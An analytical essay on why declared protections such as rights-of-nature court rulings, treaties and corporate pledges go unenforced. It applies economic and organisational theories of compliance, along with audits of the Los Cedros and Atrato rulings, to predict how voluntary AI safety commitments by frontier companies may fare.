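# Why declared protections go unenforced, and what this predicts for voluntary AI safety commitments

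## What counts as a declared protection, and what counts as keeping it

A declared protection is a public promise to protect something or limit some conduct, made by a court, a state or a company, or written in a constitution. Such promises are often not carried out in full, and the difference between what was declared and what was done is called the implementation gap. Scholars have studied this gap for decades in environmental law and industry self-regulation. Since 2023 it has also become a practical question for artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the limits on the companies building the most capable systems are the companies' own promises.

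In 2016 Colombia's Constitutional Court declared the Atrato River a subject of rights, entitled to protection and restoration. Almost ten years later, *Case study report on rights of rivers in practice* (Rodríguez-Blásquez, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence of sustained ecological improvement. In 2024 sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. No court or regulator can directly enforce that promise. The text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also lets each company change its approach if it publishes its reasons.

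Whether anyone can enforce a protection is a separate question from whether anyone carries it out. The river is still polluted despite a court order, while some of the companies may be keeping their promise even though no court backs it.

### Who makes each instrument, and who can act on a breach

Rights of nature are legal rights that belong to an ecosystem, such as a river or a forest. By December 2025, about 40 freshwater ecosystems had them, according to Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues. A river cannot sue, so people assert its rights for it, and a court or legislature often appoints a person or body, called a guardian, to do this.

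A constitutional environmental right is people's right to a healthy environment, written into a constitution. A citizen who thinks the state has violated it can sue only with standing, the legal ability to bring a case about a breach. Some other constitutional rights are organisational rights, which lasting groups with members and money exercise and can defend. For example, unions exercise the right to strike, and churches exercise the right to worship together. The right to a healthy environment has no such group attached to it by default.

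Treaties bind the states that consent to them. Summit declarations, company pledges and company policies are soft law, meaning written commitments that no court or regulator can enforce directly. A consumer-protection agency may sometimes enforce them indirectly, by treating a broken public promise as deceptive advertising.

In AI, a company pledge is usually a short text that several companies sign, often at a government's invitation. A safety framework is one company's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of the companies relevant here are frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Their frameworks generally rely on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. A typical threshold is the ability to give real help to someone trying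 to make a biological weapon.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can change it | Who can act on a breach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court ruling | A court, in a case that somebody brought | A higher court on appeal; sometimes the legislature | The parties and any guardian, by going back to court |
| Constitutional right | A constitutional assembly, a legislature or the voters | Usually a special majority or a referendum | Anyone with standing under national law |
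| Treaty | Governments, by negotiation and consent | The member states together; one state can usually leave | Other member states, and a treaty body if there is one |
| State declaration | Governments, often at a summit | Any signatory, simply by ceasing to follow it | Nobody in law; other governments and critics can protest |
| Company pledge | Companies, often with a government | Each company, for itself | Nobody directly; customers, staff and the press can object |
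| Company safety framework | One company | The same company | The company's own board and managers |
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature | A regulator or prosecutor; private people if the statute allows it |

These are the usual arrangements, but national law varies a good deal. Whether an instrument is legally binding can also change. Bangladesh's High Court gave legal personhood to the Turag and every other river in the country in 2019. A year later, an industrial company's appeal led to a decision that the ruling's 17 directives were not binding.

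The last column also depends on somebody noticing the breach. One way to notice is through a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether an organisation met a standard. Under a safety framework, the same company writes the rule, revises it and judges whether it has kept it, so an audit of this sort may be the only check.

### Adoption, compliance, outcome, durability

People who ask whether a protection "worked" may mean any of four things. Adoption means that someone with the authority to do so has issued or signed a text. Compliance means doing what the text requires, whether or not the harm it targets decreases. The outcome is the change the protection was meant to bring about, such as a cleaner river. Durability is whether the commitment survives once keeping it becomes burdensome.

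A hypothetical paper mill shows that keeping a pledge is different from reducing pollution. The mill discharges 8 milligrams of phosphorus per litre into a river, and its owners publicly pledge to stay below 10. They comply from the first day without changing anything, so the river stays as dirty as before. After some bad press, they lower the limit to 2 and install a filter that brings the discharge down to 3. The river is now cleaner than it has been in years, although the mill breaks its pledge every day. When the price of paper drops, the owners switch off the filter because it is expensive to run, let the discharge return to 8, and raise the limit back to 10.

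An inspector who compared the discharge with the pledge in force at the time would find the mill compliant at the beginning and at the end, and in violation during the only years when the river improved. The inspector would also miss that the pledge was not durable, because a discharge of 8 no longer broke the limit once the owners had put it back to 10. Anyone checking a commitment that its maker can revise therefore needs the old text as well as the current one.

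Real cases resemble the mill. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch, as Raustiala (2000) recounts in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, but the quotas changed almost nothing. The Soviet Union was later found to have falsified its catch data, so some of the recorded compliance was not real. By contrast, most drivers exceed speed limits but still drive more slowly than they would without them. States can also comply by accident. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell with output, which put those states in full compliance with many environmental treaties they had done nothing to carry out.

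Raustiala uses "effectiveness" to mean the desired change in behaviour that a rule causes. This is a more modest standard than outcome as defined above, since a mill can change its behaviour and the river can stay dirty because of the farm upstream. Its advantage is that researchers can often measure it.

A high rate of compliance is hard to interpret without knowing how much the text demanded. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But her district's orchestras may have switched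 to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to make, and they seldom negotiate ones they expect to break. Compliance therefore has to be read alongside what Downs and colleagues call the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The same idea applies to a company that promises to continue doing what it already does.

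Sociologists of organisations use the term "decoupling" for two of the failures above. The first is adoption without compliance, in which an organisation adopts a policy on paper but does not change its daily practice. The second is compliance without the outcome, in which it carries out the policy but does not achieve the policy's aim.

Compliance is also harder to check when a commitment is vague. In 2023, companies promised the White House, among other things, to empower their trust and safety teams, but it is not obvious what would break that promise. To score the companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) first had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and a different set of indicators could have produced different scores.

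Durability is the hardest of the four to judge early, because no one can see whether a commitment lasts until keeping it requires a sacrifice. The 2023 commitments formally remained in place after the executive order that the Biden administration built on them was rescinded, but that is little evidence of what a company would do if keeping its word meant holding back a profitable model.

### The main AI commitments, 2023 to December 2026

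The list includes a few statutes, to show where legal duties enter.

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make eight voluntary commitments to the White House; Wang and colleagues list eight more companies that joined in September.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early safety framework.
- November 2023: Governments at a summit in the United Kingdom issue the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, with 28 signatories by the count of the news site MeriTalk.
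- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul; the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more joined by February 2025.
- 21–22 May 2024: Ten countries and the European Union sign the Seoul Declaration, and 27 countries and the EU sign a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).
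- July 2024: Apple joins the 2023 commitments, a step announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act, a statute, enters into force, with its duties phased in over the following years.
- February 2025: A summit in Paris ends with a declaration that the United States and the United Kingdom decline to sign.
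- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, a statute that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.
- February 2026: Eighty-six countries and two international organisations endorse a declaration in New Delhi that contains no concrete commitments, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs an executive order on AI oversight, the subject of O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026); in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates ask for publication of the voluntary framework that supports it.
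- September 2026: The United States and China agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).
- 29 September 2026: Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX sign a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* describes as not legally enforceable.
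- 3 December 2026: The White House publishes deadlines of 31 December and 31 January for the accord's steps, set out in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Most of the difficulty is in working out what would have happened without the commitment. Raustiala describes two methods. A counterfactual is a reasoned guess about how events would have gone, and a natural experiment is a case where one thing changes while most others stay the same. Montana provided a natural experiment when it replaced its daytime speed limit with a duty to drive reasonably. In the first months, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent. Most of the fast drivers came from out of state, perhaps attracted by the new rule, so the increase may partly reflect a change in who was driving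 there.

Theory can explain why a sincere promise might fail and predict where, but it can't measure how often this happens. Checking a court ruling order by order shows what officials did about each one, but only in that case. Interviews can show why an order stalled. Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues interviewed eleven people, six in Bangladesh and five in Colombia, chosen for the range of positions they held. Eleven people chosen that way can describe a guardian's lack of money in detail, but their accounts can't show how common the problem is among guardians elsewhere.

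Statistics across many countries help show how often protections are kept, but they leave the causes less certain. Governments that already intend to behave well may be more likely to sign treaties. Simmons, a scholar of treaty compliance, notes that almost all studies of how treaties influence states have serious problems of this kind. States that never ratify a treaty may also absorb its norms, which would make the treaty look weaker than it is. Studies that compare companies inside and outside a voluntary programme have a similar weakness, since cleaner firms may be keener to join.

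A randomised trial deals with self-selection by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. William & Mary's *Case Selection Module*, a piece of teaching material, explains that assigning cases at random supports causal conclusions within a study, while selecting cases at random helps extend those conclusions beyond it. A trial in one industry in one place may have random assignment but not random selection, which would limit how far its conclusions extend.

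Finally, company scorecards usually rely on what the companies publish, so a zero from Wang and colleagues can mean either that a company did nothing or that it did something and didn't disclose it.

All of these methods are less reliable if researchers choose cases by their outcomes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases picked without regard to outcome, and the conclusions differed from the originals every time. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) ran simulations and found that rules for selecting cases differ strongly in how reliably they lead to valid causal conclusions.

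Fame is one of the less promising rules for choosing which cases to study. The Atrato and Turag rivers are two of about forty freshwater ecosystems with legal rights. Their rulings are well known partly because the courts were so ambitious, and that ambition may also have made the orders harder to carry out. With AI companies, the bias is probably towards those that publish detailed promises, because outsiders can check them most easily and cannot show that a company broke a safety framework it never published.

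## Why a promise made in good faith can still go unkept

Economists, sociologists and lawyers have all explained how a sincere promise can go unkept. They identify different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Best when made, costly when due

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a well-informed government that wants the best for everybody can still have good reason to abandon its own plan. In one of their examples, society as a whole would be better off if nobody built on a flood plain, so the government announces that it will not pay for dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they can work out that once the houses exist, protecting them will be the best option. So they build, and army engineers put up the levees. A law against building on the plain would have saved the cost of the levees.

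Patents pose the same problem. The promise of a patent encourages people to invent, but once the invention exists, the public would be better off if anyone could copy it. A government that always did what was best at the time would never honour a patent, and inventors would expect this.

The general version has two periods. People make a decision x₁ in the first and x₂ in the second, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and social welfare S depends on all four. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends partly on the π₂ they expect. A government that chooses π₂ in advance should therefore include this term in its calculation:

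(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

The left bracket is how much the expected policy changes people's early decision, x₁. The right bracket is how much that change is worth, both directly and through its effect on later decisions. By the second period, x₁ can no longer change, so the term drops out. A π₂ different from the one originally planned then looks best, unless one of the brackets is zero.

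Economists call this time inconsistency. It can arise without a change of government, a change of values or any surprise, and Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers need not be "stupid or evil". A company's safety pledge has the same structure if it is partly meant to influence other people. Once customers have signed contracts, researchers have taken jobs and legislators have turned to other business, the pledge has already had much of its intended effect, and what remains for the company is mostly the burden of keeping it.

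Kydland and Prescott proposed rules that are simple, so that everyone can see a deviation, and slow to change. For example, Congress could pass rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. Their proposal allows faster changes in emergencies but leaves open who decides what counts as one.

### Tying the promiser's hands

People who will need to be trusted again have a reason to keep their promises, which the two-period model leaves out. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) examined how strong this reason is for a ruler who borrows money. A ruler can make repayment believable by building up a record of good behaviour or by accepting institutions that prevent default. They concluded that a good record alone had very seldom been enough, because rulers sooner or later ran short of money. A ruler fighting a war that threatens the regime cares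 much less about being able to borrow in ten years' time. A good reputation with one lender also matters less when another lender appears. Edward I of England, for example, confiscated the wealth of the Jews, who had been a source of funds, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

The early Stuart kings were poor payers even by these standards. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. A year later he paid the interest, refused to return the principal, and demanded a renewal. The lenders then went years without interest, had their rate cut to 8 percent, and got their money back only in 1628.

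After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed the consent of Parliament, which represented wealth holders, to change the terms of a loan. Parliament could also audit the government's spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, handled the government's loans. If the government had stopped paying it interest, the Bank would have had to stop payment too, making it hard for the government to use its current loan. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697, which North and Weingast take as evidence that lenders now trusted the government.

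These institutions threatened the king, but they also removed much of his motive for defaulting, because Parliament agreed to provide enough tax revenue. North and Weingast call such an arrangement self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still want to keep the bargain after making it.

Scholars dispute how much of this was due to the constitutional changes. Murrell (2009), in *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development*, argues for the "insignificance" of the English Bill of Rights. He contrasts North and Weingast's account with Hayek's view that the settlement only summed up what already existed, a possibility that Cox (2012) also examines in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*. England's demand for loans had also risen because it was then fighting a major war with France. And the later Stuarts had already borrowed over a million pounds before they suspended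 payments in 1672. The English case clearly illustrates how tied hands could work, but it is weaker evidence that they did, because so much was changing at once.

### When each is waiting for the others

A company may be willing to make the sacrifices a promise requires only if other companies make them too. This is a collective action problem, and it has two versions that look alike to outsiders.

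Suppose two companies must each decide whether to delay a product for three months of safety testing. If both delay, each earns 10. If both rush, each earns 6. A company that delays while its rival rushes earns 3. If customers are wary of untested products, a company that rushes alone might earn 8. Each company then prefers to delay as long as it expects the other to (10 against 8), so good information about what the rival is doing may be enough for both to delay. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

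If customers will buy anything new, rushing alone might earn 14. Each company then earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and earn 6 each instead of 10. This is the prisoner's dilemma, where information about the rival doesn't help. The companies need penalties, or enough future dealings with each other to make a breach unprofitable.

A company in either situation can say that it would keep the promise if its rivals did, as some AI companies do in their safety frameworks. This is true in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it is true only if something else makes the company keep its word. No one can tell from the statement alone which game the company is in.

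Voluntary agreements can hold even when some firms free-ride. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax, and found that a sub-group of firms still has an incentive to take part. Suppose ten firms can each make one cut at a cost of 4, and a tax will cost each firm 5 unless at least six of them cut. If exactly six cut, none of them gains by leaving, because the industry would miss the target and the tax would cost more than the cut. The other four pay nothing. The agreement holds because each of the six knows that the industry would miss the target without its cut, which is harder to arrange when one firm's behaviour has little effect on total emissions.

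### Policies that never reach the work

All of these explanations assume that somebody weighs up the promise and decides to break it. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how a promise can go unkept without such a decision. Organisations adopt many of their departments, procedures and policies because society expects a proper organisation to have them. Those that conform gain legitimacy and resources, whether or not the policies help with the work. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, so an organisation that enforced them closely would mostly create a public record of its inconsistencies.

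So the policies stay in place and the staff work around them. Managers delegate to professionals, leave goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's phrase, "treat, not cure, patients". The staff assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and often work hard to keep things running smoothly. Meyer and Rowan insist that this confidence is not fraudulent. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees share it, and also tend to accept credentials at face value. The theory's most testable claim is that such organisations try to minimise inspection, because an inspection calls everyone's good faith into question.

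Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this decoupling of policy from practice has drawn attention away from a more common and more consequential kind, the decoupling of means from ends. Outsiders who demand accountability push organisations to follow their policies, even where nobody knows whether those policies work. An AI company that promises to test its models for dangerous abilities might skip the tests, or it might run them all and still miss a dangerous ability because the tests don't detect it. An auditor who checks only whether the tests took place would catch only the first failure. Bromley and Powell expect the decoupling of means from ends to make organisations more complicated internally, keep them constantly reforming and divert resources from their core goals.

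Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations, and found that firms under identical pressures let practice diverge from policy for different reasons. Managers did so intentionally, according to how they saw their own interests, when firms knew much more than their stakeholders did, but the gap emerged without anyone planning it when stakeholders wanted incompatible things. More disclosure might therefore discourage firms from faking compliance, but it would not help a firm facing conflicting demands decide which stakeholders to satisfy.

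### Pledges made to keep a law away

Many voluntary promises exist because their makers expect something worse without them. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a polluter and a regulator who can agree on a clean-up or leave the matter to the legislature. Suppose a firm cares only about expected cost and faces a possible law that would cost it $100 million. If the law has a 30 percent chance of passing, the firm will accept a voluntary clean-up costing up to $30 million, and if the chance is 80 percent, up to $80 million. In the model, the firm generally agrees to clean up more when a law is more likely. A likely enough law can, but may not, bring the clean-up to the level that is best for society. When there are several firms, each is tempted to let the others do the work, which makes an agreement less likely.

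A firm can also act before anyone threatens it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models citizens who must spend time and money to organise for a law. If firms clean up enough on their own, the remaining gain from a law is no longer worth that effort. This is not necessarily bad for the public, which gets some of the clean-up without a political fight.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A pledge can therefore prevent a stricter law even if the companies fully keep it.

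Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, considers agreements that the regulator has no legal tools to enforce. If a firm keeps such an agreement only because a law might otherwise be passed, its reason for keeping it weakens when the law becomes less likely. Several scholars whose work is reviewed in Segerson (2018), *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, think voluntary approaches work best when accompanied by a strong threat of regulation.

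### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) explains why governments make so many soft promises despite their fragility. It compares agreements along three dimensions. Obligation is how far the text legally binds the parties, precision is how clearly it specifies what they must do, and delegation is how far they have authorized a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply it. Hard law is high on all three, and an agreement becomes softer as it weakens on any of them. The hypothetical paper mill's phosphorus pledge is very precise, but it creates no legal obligation and delegates no authority.

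Abbott and Snidal argue that soft law is often the better choice because parties can agree on it faster, give up less control by joining, and correct it more easily when they learn that they have misunderstood the problem. But making rules easy to correct conflicts with Kydland and Prescott's advice to make them slow to change. A company that can quickly fix a bad safety rule can just as quickly drop a good one that has become expensive. One way to keep some flexibility while making good rules harder to drop is to allow revisions but give someone outside the company a say in them, as Parliament had over the Crown's loans.

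Human rights scholars have long argued over whether soft promises have any effect. Most human rights treaties are legally binding but weakly enforced, so a government can often ratify one without giving up much. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call the result a paradox of empty promises. Governments often ratify for appearances, and some then behave worse, perhaps because ratification shields them from criticism. But the same treaties help make human rights a legitimate cause, and activists with international connections use that legitimacy to pressure governments.

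Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), gives ratification more credit. It can put an issue on the national agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court and encourage people to organise around a right that their government has accepted. She expects this to matter most in countries that are partly democratic or in transition, because people in stable democracies have less to gain from a treaty and people under harsh autocracies have little chance to use it.

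Both sides think pressure from citizens can improve a government's behaviour, but they disagree about whether signing an agreement adds to that pressure. According to a related theory, organisational rights last better than other rights because a group can defend them. On any of these views, an unenforceable promise is worth more if it gives outsiders a text they can use and they are free to use it.

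### A worked example

A simple inequality brings several of these explanations together. A party keeps a promise when

c ≤ p(F + R) + V

Here c is the cost of keeping the promise, p the chance that someone notices a breach, F the formal penalty, R the loss of reputation or customers, and V the value of preserving the whole arrangement. Suppose an AI company has pledged to delay each new model until an outside body has tested it. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

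| Situation | c | p | F | R | V | p(F + R) + V | Kept? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pledge as made | 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 24 | 5 | 11 | Yes |
| A rival releases without testing | 18 | 0.25 | 0 | 24 | 1 | 7 | No |
| The same, with better monitoring | 18 | 0.75 | 0 | 24 | 1 | 19 | Yes |
| The delay becomes much more expensive | 30 | 0.75 | 0 | 24 | 1 | 19 | No |
| The same, with a fine for breach | 30 | 0.75 | 15 | 24 | 1 | 30.25 | Yes |

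The rival's defection changes both sides of the inequality. Waiting now loses the company customers, so c rises from 10 to 18. The arrangement is also worth less once one member has left, so V falls from 5 to 1. The company would still keep its pledge if monitoring raised p from 0.25 to 0.75. Once the cost of delay reaches 30, monitoring alone is not enough, because even certain detection raises the right-hand side only to 25.

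Monitoring still matters a great deal once there is a fine, because the chance of detection, p, multiplies the fine, F. A fine of about 15 is enough to make the company keep its promise when the chance of detection is 75 percent, but the fine would have to be 92 if that chance were 25 percent.

The first row also shows how a pledge made to forestall a law can collapse even without a rival. If V is mostly the value of avoiding legislation and the bill dies, V falls towards zero. The right-hand side then drops to 6, which is not enough to justify the company's cost of 10.

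The inequality oversimplifies. It treats R as fixed, but a company probably loses less by breaking a promise that everyone else has already broken. A government agency with no staff or money may be unable to comply whatever the penalty, which amounts to a very large c. The inequality also assumes that someone makes this calculation, but in the organisations Meyer and Rowan describe, the promise may lapse without anyone deciding to break it.

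### What each theory would lead one to observe

| Explanation | When the promise fails | Other signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time inconsistency | When a large cost falls due, even without a rival | The promiser weakens the text shortly before or after; promises last longer where others must approve changes |
| Collective action | Soon after a rival breaks or leaves the agreement | Parties with no close competitor keep their word for longer |
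| Gap between policy and practice | From the beginning | The text stays intact or even grows; the organisation resists inspection |
| Gap between means and ends | The party complies, but the outcome does not improve | Procedures and reports multiply |
| Forestalling regulation | When the threat of a law fades | Pledges appear while a law is under discussion, and the whole industry tends to join |

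Some of these signs overlap. A rival's release usually raises the cost of waiting, so a company that then drops its pledge fits both of the first two rows. Looking at what companies without close rivals do when their costs rise helps tell the two apart.

Whether a company revises its promise is more revealing. A company that takes its promise seriously enough to find it a burden has a reason to rewrite it, while one that ignores its promise can leave the wording alone because it doesn't restrict what the company does. A framework that a company keeps weakening may therefore have had more influence on the company's conduct than one that has stood unchanged for years.

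When a party keeps its promise but outcomes don't improve, the reason is also ambiguous. The promise may have been shallow, requiring only what the party would have done anyway, or it may have required the wrong means to its goal. The party will have changed its conduct only in the second case.

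## Rights-of-nature rulings, checked order by order

When a court gives rights to a river or a forest, it usually also issues orders telling particular people what to do. Researchers have checked such orders one by one for a forest in Ecuador, a river in Colombia and, in less detail, the rivers of Bangladesh, to see which kinds people obey.

### The Los Cedros ruling

Los Cedros is a cloud forest in north-western Ecuador. More than 200 species at high risk of extinction live there, including the spectacled bear, and surrounding communities get their drinking water from it. Ecuador made it a protected forest in 1994, and in 2008 became the first country to write the rights of nature into its constitution. But in 2017 the government approved copper and gold mining in two-thirds of the forest. The state mining company, Empresa Nacional Minera (ENAMI), started exploring with a Canadian partner,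 Cornerstone.

The mayor's office of Cotacachi, the local municipality, sued on the forest's behalf in 2018 and lost within a month. A provincial court reversed that decision in 2019, but only because the government had failed to consult residents. It did not consider the rights of nature. ENAMI then took the case to the Constitutional Court. In November 2021 the court held that mining would violate the right of the forest and its species to exist and regenerate. It confirmed that the permits were void and went further, banning all mining and other extraction in the forest.

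ENAMI had argued that exploration would do only minor damage. The judges applied the precautionary principle, which requires the state to prevent harm that may be permanent, even when the science is uncertain.

The 2021 ruling went further than the 2019 one. A government that loses a case because it failed to consult people can consult them and issue the permits again, but the ban removed that option.

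### The 2024 audit

The NYU MOTH Project's *The Impact of the Rights of Nature* (2024) is an audit of the ruling by a team at New York University's law school. They visited the forest in October 2022 and May 2024, read the official records and interviewed people involved in enforcement. They then scored compliance with each order as of June 2024:

- 1: acting against the order
- 2: has not complied
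- 3: has complied with notable issues
- 4: has complied with minor issues
- 5: has fully complied

The ministry in the table is the environment ministry. The Ombudsman's Office is a public body that defends people's rights against the state.

| Order | Who had to act | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the forest, remove anything built there and replant | ENAMI and Cornerstone | 5 |
| Write a management plan with six required elements | Ministry | 4 |
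| Include residents, local governments and scientists in the plan | Ministry | 3 |
| Accompany and monitor the planning | Ombudsman's Office; ministry | 5; 3 |
| Report to the court on the plan within 30 days | Ministry; Ombudsman's Office | 4; 4 |
| Take all other measures needed to preserve the forest | Ministry | 2 |
| Reform the rules for environmental permits within a year | Ministry | 2 |
| Do nothing in the forest that violates its rights | Everyone | 4 |
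| Train the officials who issue permits within 90 days | Ministry; Ombudsman's Office | 3; 4 |
| Inspect the forest every quarter for a year | Ombudsman's Office | 3 |
| Guarantee the rights of nature in all relevant decisions | All public authorities | 2 |

The auditors are not neutral, because their project promotes the rights of nature as well as studying them. This might incline them to credit the ruling and blame the government, and their scores roughly fit that pattern. The ministry did not respond to their requests for comment. But their central finding, that the companies had gone, has other support. Inspectors from the Ombudsman's Office found the same, as did staff of the Los Cedros Scientific Station, who monitor the forest with camera traps and satellite data.

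Mining work stopped the month after the ruling, according to Verfassungsblog's *Are Rights of Nature Working?* (2024), a summary by two members of the audit team. The order was easy to carry out because it applied to two known companies that needed permits to work in the forest and no longer had them. They had only cut trails, set up temporary camps and taken samples, so they had little to remove. By 2023 the forest had largely grown back, so the Ombudsman's Office concluded that the companies did not need to replant anything. The perfect score partly reflects how small the task was. If the ruling had come after the companies had built a mine and hired hundreds of local people, the same order would have been much harder to carry out.

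The ministry did worst on its broadest duties. The auditors found no measure it had taken to preserve the forest apart from the management plan, and no change to the permit rules. The order to change those rules at least had a deadline, and it required the ministry to report back to the court after a year. The ministry does not appear to have reported back.

Supervision may explain some of the difference. On every order where the ministry scored above 2, the court had also given the Ombudsman's Office a role. In January 2022 its staff wrote to ask the ministry what it had done, and got no reply. In March they wrote again and notified the ministry's highest authority. The ministry answered four days later, and began work on the plan in April. The Ombudsman's Office also had to ask twice before the ministry helped organise the training. Nobody had a comparable role in the two orders on which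 the ministry scored 2. But the supervised orders were also more specific, and there are too few orders to separate the effect of supervision from that of clear instructions.

The ministry's seven scores average exactly 3, which is generous in one respect, because the table has no separate row for the ministry's failure to carry out its plan. The court had ordered it to produce a plan but had not clearly made it responsible for carrying the plan out. The ministry published the plan in November 2022 after involving ten communities, compared with three for an earlier plan that it had never approved. By mid-2024 it had not followed through on any of the plan's action items. One committee, set up to monitor the ministry, finished its term without producing a report because its members disagreed about mining. A second committee, which was supposed to run the forest, never began operating.

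The training order shows the same weakness on a smaller scale. The ministry ran the one-day course late but otherwise as ordered, once in person for 49 officials and once online for more than a hundred. The course was meant to stop officials from issuing permits like the ones for Los Cedros, but the Ombudsman's Office reported afterwards that the permit process still needed review.

The auditors believe that without the ruling, Los Cedros would "in all likelihood" have suffered the same damage as other mined forests. This is plausible but not certain, because many exploration projects never become mines. The provincial court had also annulled the permits two years earlier on ordinary consultation grounds. The rights-of-nature ruling added a ban that a better consultation could not undo, but the value of that ban depends on whether anyone would have sought permits again.

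### Ecuador since the audit

The politics have since become less favourable. In 2025 the government merged the environment ministry into the energy ministry, so the officials who must take the "necessary measures" to protect the forest now work alongside those who promote mining. In November 2025 voters rejected a proposal for an assembly to write a new constitution, which could have dropped the rights of nature, but a new mining law followed in February 2026.

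The Los Cedros ban should still hold legally because it rests on the constitution, which survived the referendum and outranks an ordinary mining law. A licensed company would need a permit that the court has forbidden the government to issue.

Conditions in the forest are less clear, because the NYU team's evidence stops in May 2024. By then the team had found three small ranches inside the forest and warned that roads built for nearby mines could let in loggers, hunters and illegal gold miners. None of these people depends on a permit that a court could annul. Keeping them out takes rangers and money, which the management plan was supposed to provide. In practice the work fell to the Scientific Station, a team of twelve whose tourism income had dropped as violence in Ecuador increased. The forest's only landholder, who had led its defence for decades, had also recently died, so it was unclear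 who would control the land.

### The Atrato, ten years on

Colombia's Constitutional Court gave the government a much larger job in 2016. The Atrato basin had been damaged by decades of mechanised gold mining, in which miners dig up the riverbed with heavy machinery and use mercury to extract the gold. Rodríguez-Blásquez and colleagues count 13 orders in the ruling. Richardson and Bustos (2023), in *Implementing Nature's Rights in Colombia*, describe ten, the first three of which only find that the government had violated residents' rights. The main ones that required action were these:

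| Order | What the court required | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Guardians from the state and the communities | The guardians are active but have no budget of their own |
| 5 | A plan to clean up and restore the basin, and its implementation | The government adopted a plan in December 2019, with a horizon of 2040, and revised it in 2025 |
| 6 | An end to illegal mining | Security forces destroyed machinery, but mining continued |
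| 7 | Recovery of traditional livelihoods and food security | Funding has reached some community enterprises, through separate programmes |
| 8 | Studies of mercury and other poisons and their effects on health | Progress was minimal by the end of 2021 |
| 9 | A committee to follow up the ruling | The committee has published several reports |

*Cumplimiento de las Sentencias T-622 de 2016 y T-445 de 2016* (2022), an audit by Colombia's comptroller general, the Contraloría General de la República, examined compliance with several of these orders up to the end of 2021. The overall verdict was adverse material non-compliance. The auditors reported that the clean-up plan was not yet under way and that officials had issued mining licences to applicants who did not meet the requirements. The pandemic and poor security limited their site visits, so they relied heavily on documents.

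They also checked whether agencies had fixed the 28 problems found in a 2019 audit. The auditor had legal authority and had told the agencies exactly what was wrong, but more than two years later only five of the fixes had worked.

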